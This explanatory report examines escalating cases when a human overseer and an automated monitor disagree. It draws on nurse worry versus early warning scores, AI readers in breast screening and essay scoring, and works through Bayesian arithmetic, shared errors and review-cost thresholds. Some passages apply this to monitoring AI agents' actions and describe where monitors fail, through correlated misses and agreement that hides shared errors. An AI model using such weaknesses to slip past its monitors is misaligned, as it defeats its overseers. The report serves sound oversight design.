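# Using disagreement between human intuition and automated monitors as an escalation trigger

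## What does it mean to escalate when a person and a monitor disagree?

Disagreement-triggered escalation is a rule for choosing which cases to examine closely. A person and an automated system each judge the same case, and if their verdicts conflict, the case goes to a slower, more expensive and more reliable review. A testing company has used such a rule for exam essays, breast-screening programmes use one for pairs of human readers, and hospital wards use similar rules. The idea appeals to organisations that watch for rare, harmful events and cannot examine everything in depth. It is less clear whether the rule works, because people sometimes disagree with machines for bad reasons.

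### A worried nurse and a normal score

A man is recovering on a hospital ward after an operation, and a nurse measures his vital signs on her afternoon round. Hospitals in England turn these measurements into a score using the method in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). It covers six signs: breathing rate, blood oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, which includes new confusion. Each sign adds up to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and needing extra oxygen adds 2, so the total runs from 0 to 20. At 5, a ward doctor or acute-team nurse should review the patient urgently, and at 7, a team with critical-care skills should come. This man's score is 1, for a slightly fast pulse.

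The nurse is worried anyway, though she can't say what is wrong. The patient has joked with the staff since he arrived, and today he barely answers. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 22 articles on the subject, calls such changes "soft signs" and includes a boisterous patient turning sombre among its examples.

The nurse is what this report will call the overseer, the person who judges a case and can ask for a review of it. Her worry is a gut judgment, a quick verdict that comes before any systematic analysis and often without stated reasons. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* adopts a nearly identical definition of intuition, "a judgment without a rationale".

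The early warning score is the monitor here, an automated system that scores each case for how likely it is to be harmful or wrong. NEWS2 is simple enough for a nurse to add up on paper, and in other settings the monitor is a large neural network, but both are used in the same way. A flag is a verdict of "suspicious", which can come from the overseer or the monitor. The monitor flags a case when its score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. In this case the nurse flags the patient but the monitor does not, because the patient's score of 1 is below the urgent-review threshold of 5.

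The two verdicts disagree, since one is a flag and the other a clearance. If the hospital has a rule that a mismatch leads to a review, the rule is a trigger, and sending the man to that review is escalation. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* is a scheme that gives patients, families and staff a route to a second opinion. Under its core standards, a clinician with the right skills who is not directly responsible for the patient's care should come promptly, consider the concern and the patient's whole condition, and tell whoever raised the concern what came of it. Any member of staff who thinks a patient is deteriorating and is getting no response can use this route. Hospital trusts must have the scheme in place by 31 March 2027. Its reviews are "rapid" in the sense that the reviewer arrives soon, but they still take much longer than a glance at a chart.

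If the reviewer finds an early infection that has not yet changed the vital signs, the low score was a miss, meaning a bad case that was not flagged. If the man just slept badly and is fed up, the nurse's worry was a false alarm, meaning a flag on a case where nothing was wrong. How often each happens depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that are actually bad. If 10 of every 1,000 patients on such wards are deteriorating on a given day, the base rate is 1%.

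### The four combinations of verdicts

Each judge either flags a case or does not, which gives four combinations.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags | Both flag (nurse worried, score 7) | Human-only flag (nurse worried, score 1) |
| Overseer does not flag | Monitor-only flag (nurse at ease, score 7) | Neither flags (nurse at ease, score 1) |

A person and a monitor disagree when only one of them flags a problem, and both versions of this happen on hospital wards. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* describes nurses who were concerned about patients whose scores triggered nothing, and staff who did not act on a high score because "that is usual for the patient".

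An organisation can act on one kind of mismatch and ignore the other. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a centre that added a review for cases flagged only by the monitor. Human readers first decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, without seeing the AI tool's output. If they decided against recall and the tool's output was "recall", two or three senior readers looked at the images again. The worried nurse's case is the opposite mismatch, where only the human is concerned. It is harder for the overseer, because she has to start the escalation herself despite a reassuring number on the chart. The chance that a case is bad also differs from cell to cell, as calculated in the next section.

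A mismatch trigger does not help patients whom neither the nurse nor the score flags. Mistakes that the overseer and monitor make on the same cases more often than chance would produce are called shared errors, and they are hard to count afterwards. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, sorted a Brazilian hospital's emergency-team calls into those made for worry alone, for abnormal vital signs alone, and for both. Such records cannot fill the table's fourth cell, patients whom neither flagged, because no one made a call for them.

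The table is also only as reliable as the separation between the two judgments. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes how English breast screening can keep its two readers' opinions separate. When the readers choose blind reporting, the software shows the second reader the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. This guards against what radiologists call "alliterative error", in which one reader's conclusion influences the next reader to agree. Hospital wards have no such masking, and the nurse who feels uneasy about a patient has often just taken the patient's measurements, so she may know the score before she has formed her own judgment.

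### Four arrangements that resemble it

Suppose the overseer and the monitor each flag 50 out of 1,000 cases, and 20 of those cases are the same. Then the overseer alone flags 30, the monitor alone flags 30, and neither flags the other 920. A mismatch trigger sends the 60 cases that only one of them flagged to deeper review. It doesn't send the 20 that both flagged, because the organisation treats their agreement as reason enough to act, by recalling the woman for tests or calling the emergency team.

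Escalating on any flag would send all 80. Strictly speaking, most wards with a "worried" criterion use this rule, including the one in the opening case. The Royal College of Physicians recommends an urgent review for any concern about a patient, whatever the score, so the man gets his review because the nurse flagged him, regardless of his low score. *Advanced practice providers versus medical residents as leaders of rapid response teams* describes a similar rule at a Dutch hospital, where staff can call the team for a score of 3 or more on a related scale or for a nurse's substantiated worry.

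Breast screening centres use both rules. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with an AI tool in cases from two London centres. One centre sends a case to arbitration, a further reading that settles the decision, only when the two readers disagree about recall. The other also arbitrates cases that both readers would recall. These extra arbitrations can catch false alarms that both readers raise, but they take more of the reviewers' time.

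A monitor can escalate cases when its own confidence is low, without a second judge. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys models that assess their confidence in each prediction and abstain when a mistake is likely, leaving the case to a human expert. Texas uses this approach to score school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a scoring engine marks every written answer in English and attaches a confidence value. Human scorers then mark the low-confidence answers, which are often borderline between two marks, and unusual ones, such as answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with the engine's training material. To check the engine, they also mark enough other answers to bring their total to at least a quarter of all answers.

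The GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, used a true mismatch trigger for the same kind of task. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) explains that one person and a program called e-rater each marked every essay. If the marks agreed, the human mark stood. If they diverged, a second person read the essay and the result was the average of the two human marks, unless those differed by more than a point, in which case a third person read it. The program's mark never counted toward the result and was used only to flag essays where one human reading might not be enough.

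The contrast matters most when a monitor is confident but wrong. A NEWS2 score of 1 is far below the threshold of 5, so a rule that escalated only borderline scores would miss the quiet man, and it would take a second judge to notice him.

Averaging the two judgments has a different purpose, which is to produce a single better estimate. Suppose the overseer and the monitor each rate suspicion from 0 to 100, and the organisation acts when the average reaches 50. Ratings of 80 from the overseer and 10 from the monitor average 45, as do two ratings of 45. Neither case leads to action, and the average doesn't show that the overseer and monitor disagreed sharply in the first case but agreed in the second. A mismatch trigger uses that difference to decide where more effort should go.

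The last arrangement lets the overseer overrule the score with no further review. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, observed Danish wards where nurses could change a patient's score by anything from −4 to +6 points based on their own assessment. Under the British thresholds, a nurse who added 4 points to a score of 1 would trigger an urgent review, so an upward change works much like escalation. But a nurse who took 4 points off a score of 8 would move the patient from the emergency band to the low one, and nobody else would have to review the case. A mismatch trigger would send that patient to a tie-breaker, a further person whose judgment settles the mismatch.

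### Why anyone would want it

Deep review takes a lot of effort, and few people can do it. Warren and colleagues, for example, put the United Kingdom's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. Bad cases are also rare. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who picked cases at random would review about a hundred for each bad one. Reviewers therefore need a way to select cases, and a conflict between two quick judgments is a practical signal because it takes almost no effort to detect once both judgments exist.

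The person and the monitor may fail on different cases. NEWS2 leaves out pain and urine output, and the Royal College of Physicians warns that it may be unreliable in patients with spinal cord injuries, whose pulse and blood pressure can fluctuate for reasons unrelated to acute illness. A nurse at the bedside has private information, meaning relevant information that she can perceive but the monitor does not receive. But she also gets tired and has other patients to see, while the score gives the same points for the same pulse at any hour.

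If every case is either bad or fine, then whenever the person and the monitor disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The case may still be fine, because the error may be a false alarm, and a trigger that mostly turned up false alarms would use up the reviewer time it was meant to save. The workload also depends on how often the person and the monitor disagree, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that real data on how often people and AI disagree remain scarce.

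AI agents worsen the shortage of reviewers. They carry out tasks on their own in many steps, such as editing files or running programs, and take more actions than people can read. Developers can have a monitor score every action and have people review only a few. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, calls for this kind of "selective human oversight". Its open questions include when to involve people and how to resolve disagreements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to get a reviewer's independent judgment before showing the reviewer the agent's recommendation, and to compare human verdicts with the monitor's decisions.

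### The main worry

Some mismatches will be noise and reflect nothing about the case. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel uneasy about a patient she would have passed at noon, and a score can go from 4 to 5 because a pulse rose slightly past a cutoff. Reducing each judgment to "flag" or "no flag" makes this worse. A slightly uneasy nurse and a score of 4 hardly differ, but they count as a mismatch just as a frightened nurse and a score of 0 do.

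The other possible cause of disagreement is distrust of machines. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Nurses told Langkjaer and colleagues that NEWS and its escalation protocol could be rigid and deprive them of their independence. That complaint may well be fair, but if a nurse flags a patient partly because she resents the chart, her flag partly reflects her view of the chart and is weaker evidence about the patient.

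The opposite habit, automation bias, is also harmful. It means accepting an automated output without enough independent checking. An overseer with this bias will seldom disagree with the monitor, even when a patient's condition ought to worry her. The records of a ward where nurses defer to the score would look much like those of a ward where nurses' independent judgments match it.

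## When does a mismatch carry information?

A mismatch carries information if it changes the chance that the case is bad. It justifies escalation only if that chance is high enough to make a review worthwhile. Checking both conditions takes only simple arithmetic, given the base rate, the shares of bad and good cases that the overseer and the monitor each flag, and how often they make the same mistakes.

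### The chance that a case is bad in each cell

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are bad, the same 1% base rate as on the hospital ward. The overseer flags 60% of the bad cases and 10% of the good ones. The monitor flags 80% of the bad cases and 5% of the good ones, so it is more accurate on both counts. Their errors are independent, so if the monitor misses a bad case, the overseer is no more likely than usual to miss it too, and the same goes for false alarms.

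The worried nurse's patient belongs in the human-only cell. The monitor misses 20 of the 100 bad cases, and the overseer flags 60% of those, which is 12. The overseer also flags 990 of the 9,900 good cases, and the monitor leaves 95% of these unflagged, which averages 940.5 over many such batches. So 12 of the 952.5 human-only flags, or 1.3%, are bad cases. The same method gives the figures for the other cells.

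| | Bad cases | Good cases | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 48 | 49.5 | 49% |
| Monitor-only flag | 32 | 445.5 | 6.7% |
| Human-only flag | 12 | 940.5 | 1.3% |
| Neither flags | 8 | 8,464.5 | 0.09% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same shares and explains them. It is easiest to use with odds, and the starting odds that a case is bad are 1 to 99. Each verdict multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the verdict occurs on bad cases than on good ones. An overseer's flag occurs on 60% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, so it multiplies the odds by 6. A clearance from the monitor occurs on 20% of bad cases and 95% of good ones, so it multiplies them by about 0.21. A human-only flag therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.26, because the two verdicts almost cancel out. A monitor-only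 flag has ratios of 16 and 0.44, so it multiplies the odds by about 7.

Disagreement is therefore two signals of different strength. In this example, a monitor-only flag is five times as likely to be a bad case as a human-only flag. An organisation that pools the two has 44 bad cases among 1,430 mismatches, or 3.1%. That is less than half the rate for monitor-only flags and more than double the rate for human-only flags.

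Only 0.2% of the cases that the monitor clears are bad. Among the cleared cases that the overseer flags, 1.3% are bad, about six times the rate, so the overseer's judgment does carry some information.

Data from real programmes can fill in most of the same table. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women at six German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI tool's output, and a consensus meeting then discussed every case that either radiologist or the tool had flagged. Subtracting the reported totals gives three of the four cells. The radiologists and the tool both flagged 362 women, of whom 92 had cancer (25%). The tool alone flagged 861, with 10 cancers (1.2%), and the radiologists alone flagged 1,041, with 13 cancers (also 1.2%). The detection rate across all the women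 was 0.75%. The two kinds of mismatch were therefore about equally informative here, and a woman in either group was only a little more likely to have cancer detected than a woman picked at random.

Cancer rates were less even in a Swedish study of almost 55,000 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists and an AI tool. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 19 of the 1,886 examinations flagged only by the tool turned out to be cancer (1.0%), compared with 9 of the 1,858 flagged by one radiologist alone (0.5%). After a consensus discussion, 263 of the radiologists' cases were recalled for further tests, but only 86 of the tool's. The cancer counts leave out any cancers in women who weren't recalled, so the real gap may be wider.

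### Changing one assumption at a time

The strength of each mismatch depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | Monitor-only flags that are bad | Human-only flags that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Overseer flags 1% of good cases instead of 10% | 6.1% | 11% |
| Overseer catches 30% of the monitor's misses instead of 60% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
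| Monitor flags 20% of the overseer's false alarms instead of 5% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| Base rate is 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The overseer's false alarm rate matters most. If she flags only 1% of good cases, she still finds the same 12 bad cases that the monitor missed, but she flags 94 good cases alongside them instead of 940. Then 11% of the cases that only she flags are bad, which is a stronger signal than the monitor's lone flags. An overseer who rarely raises false alarms is worth hearing even if she misses many bad cases.

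Shared misses have the opposite effect, making the overseer's lone flags less informative. In the original example, she caught 60% of the monitor's misses, the same as her rate for bad cases overall. Suppose she catches only 30% of them, perhaps because patients with normal vital signs also tend to look well. She still flags 60 bad cases in all, but the monitor has already flagged 54 of them, leaving 6 among her 946.5 lone flags, or 0.6%. That is below the base rate, so the organisation would find more bad cases by reviewing the same number of cases at random.

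*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in pairs of infection tests: when the tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people the first has missed. The formula in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* accounts for this with a covariance term. Under independence, the chance that a bad case becomes a human-only flag is the overseer's catch rate times the monitor's miss rate, or 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Shared misses reduce that product by their covariance, which is 0.06 in the altered example, so half as many bad cases become human-only flags.

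Shared false alarms make mismatches slightly more informative, because good cases that only the overseer or only the monitor would have flagged are now flagged by both. If the monitor flags 20% of the overseer's false alarms and its total number of flags stays the same, the share of bad cases among human-only flags rises to 1.5%. Agreement becomes less informative, because the share of bad cases among those both flag drops from 49% to about 20%.

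When the base rate is lower, cases in every cell are less likely to be bad. With 10 bad cases in 10,000, even cases that only the monitor flags are bad less than 1% of the time, and cases that both the human and the monitor flag are bad about 9% of the time. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* makes a similar point about a rare disease, for which one positive test is negligible evidence. Repeated tests eventually give a clear answer, but only if their errors are independent given whether the patient has the disease.

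### How much do errors overlap in practice?

Much of this depends on how common shared misses are. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through data on patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If errors were independent, the second would catch 90% of whatever the first had missed, and the pair would catch 99%. But the one missed cancer tested negative again, so the pair caught 90%. That result depends on a single patient, so it is weak evidence. The 1,299 patients without cancer are a better guide. With independent errors, both tests would have cleared 81% of them, but both cleared 86%, which suggests shared false alarms. Repeating one test is an extreme case, because a nurse and a chart differ more than two runs of the same test do.

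The overlap between AI models is closer to what a monitoring organisation would face if it replaced the overseer with a second machine. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of language models judge the same true-or-false claims, using 15 models and five datasets. They compared the models' written answers with verdicts from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. An error here meant accepting a false claim, the equivalent of a miss.

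Their formula splits the rate at which both judges miss into two parts:

rate of joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example, the overseer misses 40% of bad cases and the monitor misses 20%, so if their misses are independent (ρ = 0), both miss 8% of bad cases. In the altered example, the overseer catches only 30% of the monitor's misses, so both miss 14%, a correlation of about 0.31. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 between the models' probes, depending on the kind of probe and on whether both models came from the same family. The correlation in the altered example is within this range, so it is realistic, at least for pairs of machines.

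They also calculated the share of the better judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing. For probes, it averaged 39% or 43%, depending on the kind of probe. In the example, the overseer exposes 60% or 30% of the monitor's errors. If she exposed 40%, about 0.8% of the cases that only she flags would be bad, which is still below the base rate.

Using a second judge from a different model family helped only a little. With one kind of probe, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, joint misses didn't fall at all. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the two models were, and a second judge that is more different but less accurate can leave joint misses unchanged.

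A person may differ from a machine more than two machines differ from each other. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked people and image classifiers to label 4,800 noise-degraded pictures. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. This somewhat supports using a human overseer. But the estimate describes underlying confidence in each label, not right-or-wrong errors, so the 0.4 can't be used directly in the formula above. The classifiers were also image networks of that period, and the result may not hold for current models or for harder judgments.

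*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* states that two tests can reasonably be assumed independent only when they rest on different biology. When a nurse has just counted a patient's breaths, her judgment partly repeats the score, which includes the breathing rate. Information that only she has, such as that he has stopped joking, is closer to a separate test. A later section describes how statisticians can check whether overseers have such information.

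### When a review is worth its cost

Even a mismatch with a low chance of being bad can deserve a review if a missed case does enough damage. A review has a cost every time, whether or not it finds anything. It brings a benefit only if the case is bad and the reviewer recognises this, and the benefit is then the harm avoided. So the organisation should escalate when:

chance the case is bad × chance that review catches it × harm avoided > cost of review

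The lowest chance of a bad case that justifies a review is the review's cost divided by the product of its catch rate and the harm avoided per catch. If a review costs 2 units, catches 80% of bad cases and avoids 200 units of harm per catch, the cut-off is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 1.25%.

Human-only flags, at 1.26%, are barely above the 1.25% cut-off. Reviewing all 952.5 of them would cost 1,905 units and avoid 1,920 units of harm, a gain of 15. Reviewing the 477.5 monitor-only flags would cost 955 units and avoid 5,120. If review caught 75% of bad cases instead of 80%, the cut-off would rise to 1.33% and the human-only flags would fall below it. Whether they are worth reviewing therefore depends on how accurately reviewers settle mismatches. The later discussion of second looks covers the evidence on this.

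Pooling the two kinds of mismatch would hide all this. Of the two kinds together, 3.1% are bad, which is well above the cut-off, so an organisation that tracked only "disagreements" would conclude that all of them were worth reviewing. It would conclude the same even if the overseer caught only 30% of the monitor's misses, because the pooled share would still be 2.3%. But it would then spend 1,893 units on human-only flags to avoid 960 units of harm.

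The escalation rule is a special case of a model that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) defines the threshold as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. It equals the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of treating a sick one. For a review, the harm on a good case is the cost of the review, and the net benefit on a bad case is the expected harm avoided minus that cost. In the example these are 2 and 158, so the threshold is again 2 ÷ (2 + 158) = 1.25%.

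Calculating the threshold matters because the one people choose themselves can be far from the calculated one. de Rooij and colleagues describe surveys in which health workers named the probability of tuberculosis at which they would start treatment. The figure was 52.5% among 28 respondents in Rwanda and 25% among 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The threshold calculated from the harms and benefits was between 2% and 12%. One explanation in the review is that clinicians give more weight to a death they cause by treating than to one they allow by not treating. Starting months of drug treatment is a bigger step than asking a colleague to look at a case, so reviewers may well be less cautious. But if an organisation set its cut-off by intuition at 25%, no mismatch in the example would reach review.

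"Cost" in the rule should include more than the reviewer's salary. A woman recalled after a mammogram may have a needle biopsy she didn't need, and a wrongly halted computer job may delay other people's work. The rule also depends on reviewers having time for every case above the cut-off. When they don't, reviewing one case means skipping another, and the cost includes whatever the reviewer would have found in the skipped case.

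### Why agreement proves nothing

An organisation can learn something about its two judges without ever finding out which cases were bad. On a yes-or-no question, each disagreement means exactly one error, as noted earlier, and each agreement means either none or two. Adding up over all cases:

overseer's errors + monitor's errors = disagreements + 2 × cases where both are wrong

The last term can't be negative, so the two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. In the original example, the overseer makes 1,030 errors (40 misses and 990 false alarms) and the monitor makes 515. These 1,545 errors equal the 1,430 disagreements plus twice the 57.5 cases that both get wrong. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves the same identity, rearranged, for predictors that vote on yes-or-no questions. The rate at which two of them are both wrong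 is their average error rate minus half their disagreement rate.

This bound is useful to someone who has only the verdicts. If the overseer and the monitor disagree on 14.3% of cases, at least one of them must be wrong on 7.15% or more, though the bound doesn't show which. A supplier who claims that its monitor is 99% accurate is then implying that the overseer is wrong on at least 13.3% of cases.

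*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this reasoning. Two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, but complete agreement doesn't rule out any combination of scores. The method uses only the tallies of the experts' answers and checks them against every possible answer key. If no key would let both experts reach a required accuracy, at least one of them has fallen short. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the method to 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of people had both compared each pair, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. The tallies alone proved that GPT-4 or the panel was right less than half the time on at least one of the three verdicts, but they couldn't show which.

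Agreement gives no comparable guarantee. If the overseer and the monitor agree on every case, they may both be perfect or may be making all the same mistakes. Partial overlap in their mistakes is just as hard to see. When the overseer in the example catches 30% of the monitor's misses instead of 60%, the number of bad cases that neither flags rises by three-quarters, from 8 to 14. The number of disagreements falls from 1,430 to 1,418, which would look like a slight improvement to anyone watching the disagreement rate.

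In the German screening study, Lehnen and colleagues report that the two radiologists and the AI tool together had a sensitivity of 100%, detecting 115 of 115 cancers. But the consensus meeting only discussed women whom a radiologist or the tool had flagged. The other 13,092 went back to routine screening after two years, and any cancers among them are missing from both the number detected and the total. The 100% therefore results from how the study counted cancers, and the true sensitivity is unknown.

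A consistency check can sometimes reveal a shared error even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked their models about pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. After the researchers adjusted for the models' habit of answering yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false on three of the datasets. Without the right answers, the check could certify that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. It is also unclear how to use the check on a hospital ward, because a patient has no opposite to ask a nurse about.

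### When both judgments are graded

Yes-or-no flags discard a lot of information. If the overseer and the monitor each give a probability, the organisation can measure how far apart they are and no longer has to treat slight unease and a borderline score as opposites. But it needs to compare like with like. A nurse's worry of 7 out of 10 and a NEWS2 score of 3 out of 20 are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

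A proposal for intensive care sets out what a meaningful subtraction would require. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, suggest running two separate models on each patient. One reads the measurements, such as vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. The other reads the notes that doctors and nurses write. Each estimates the probability of the same event, for example that the patient will deteriorate in a defined way within the next 6 or 12 hours. The discordance score is:

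D = logit(probability from the measurements) − logit(probability from the notes)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The notes stand in for the clinicians' opinion, so a worry that nobody wrote down doesn't affect the score.

The human and the monitor must estimate the probability of the same event, because otherwise they can appear to disagree even when both are correct. For example, a nurse might think there is a 20% chance that a patient will need intensive care by morning, while a model gives a 2% chance that he will die within a month.

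Both must also be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of turning out badly do so. Suppose an overseer ranks patients perfectly but states odds that are ten times too high, so that she puts a patient's risk at 17% when it is really 2%. Even if the monitor were perfectly calibrated, D would be off by 2.3 for every patient on the ward, and a trigger based on D would mostly detect her exaggeration. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that miscalibration can also develop over time. If one model's calibration drifts, for instance because software has begun to write the notes, every patient's score shifts even though nothing about the patients has changed. They want hospitals to monitor each model's calibration separately and to suspend alerts when the scores shift without a change in the number of deteriorating patients.

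The logit scale gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. Going from 2% to 10% and going from 50% to 58% are both increases of eight percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by more than five and the second by only 1.4. For an organisation looking for rare events, the first change matters much more.

The score keeps its sign because, as with the four cells, the two directions of disagreement mean different things. A positive D means the measurements look worse than the notes suggest, which is the graded version of a monitor-only flag. A negative D means the clinicians are more concerned than the measurements justify, as the nurse was about the quiet patient. Taking the absolute value would merge the two and again leave the organisation with a pooled figure that describes neither.

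Even a calibrated, signed gap is not enough to decide whether a case needs review. Suppose the monitor puts one patient's risk at 0.1% and the overseer puts it at 0.5%, while for a second patient they say 10% and 36%. The gap in logits is about the same for both patients. With the 1.25% cut-off from the earlier example, the first patient would not need a review whichever judge was right, but the second would. The escalation rule depends on the chance that the case is bad given both judgments, and the size of the gap is only part of that. Combining two probabilities into one is a separate problem, studied in research on averaged forecasts.

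Shared information is a problem here too, because clinicians copy blood pressures and lactate readings into their notes, and a model trained on the notes would learn to use those numbers. D would then compare two versions of the same measurements. Martin-Loeches and Cai propose removing the numbers before training but keeping interpretations, such as a remark that the lactate "is climbing". They also ask developers to report how strongly the two probabilities correlate, because the correlation limits how informative D can be. An alert would require the uncertainty interval around D to exclude zero, and the mismatch would normally have to persist after the next opportunity to write a note.

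No one has yet tested any of this prospectively, by having clinicians examine discordant patients as they arise and record what was going on. Martin-Loeches and Cai acknowledge this, and until someone runs such tests they regard the score as a sign that the record is inconsistent, not as evidence that staff have missed anything. A positive score might mean unrecognised deterioration, but it might also mean that staff have recognised the problem without writing it down, that someone copied yesterday's note, that a sensor is faulty, or that one of the models is wrong. No one knows how often each explanation applies, and those frequencies would largely determine how many alerts were worth a doctor's time.

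Negative scores will be harder to test. If a worried doctor starts a treatment early and the patient never deteriorates, the worry may look like a false alarm even though it was justified. If the study instead counts the treatment as the deterioration, the worry looks accurate just because it led to the treatment. Martin-Loeches and Cai prefer to define deterioration by something that writing a note can't cause, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure. They would also have reviewers judge separately whether each concern rested on information missing from the measurements.

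## When is a gut feeling worth acting on?

The overseer in the earlier example flagged 60% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, but those figures were illustrative. Some real overseers do much better, and others do barely better than chance. Much of the difference comes from what they are judging and how they learned to judge it.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, whose snap decisions were often good, while his colleague Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitive judgment often failed. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed on when to trust professional intuition, and in 2009 they published their joint view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They set two conditions. The environment must offer regular cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice,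 with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Both conditions follow from the idea that intuition is a form of recognition. A small child recognises a dog without being able to list its features, and a gut judgment can likewise be sound even if the person can't explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal intensive care nurses who detected life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

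Cues can be regular without predicting the outcome every time. Poker players can learn to recognise a good bet even though good bets often lose. But practice doesn't help when there are no regular cues to learn. Kahneman and Klein say this is true of the future price of a single stock and of long-term political events, which experienced experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

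People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early-twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he spread the disease. His hunches kept coming true, so he had no reason to doubt them.

The conditions apply to tasks, so the same person can have good intuition for one part of a job and poor intuition for another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at picking up signs of fraud. The example came from a colleague in a personal communication, so it is an informed opinion, not a measurement. It is still discouraging for anyone who watches for misconduct, because people try to hide fraud.

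### Why confidence is a poor guide

How sure overseers feel about a case may be a poor guide to whether it should be escalated. Kahneman had reason to distrust such confidence from his own experience assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

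Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, whatever its quality, so thin but repetitive evidence can be very convincing. An overseer who reads three log entries will feel surer if they all agree, even if the same faulty sensor produced all three. Good and bad hunches also feel the same to the person who has them, so she can't tell them apart by introspection.

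Strong feelings may sometimes be more accurate than mild ones, but an organisation can't assume this until it has compared them with outcomes, as researchers at the Mayo Clinic in the United States did with nurses.

### How well nurses' worry predicts deterioration

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and again whenever their view changed. A 0 or 1 meant the nurse didn't think the patient was deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 expressed increasing worry. The data cover 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift, usually eight hours).

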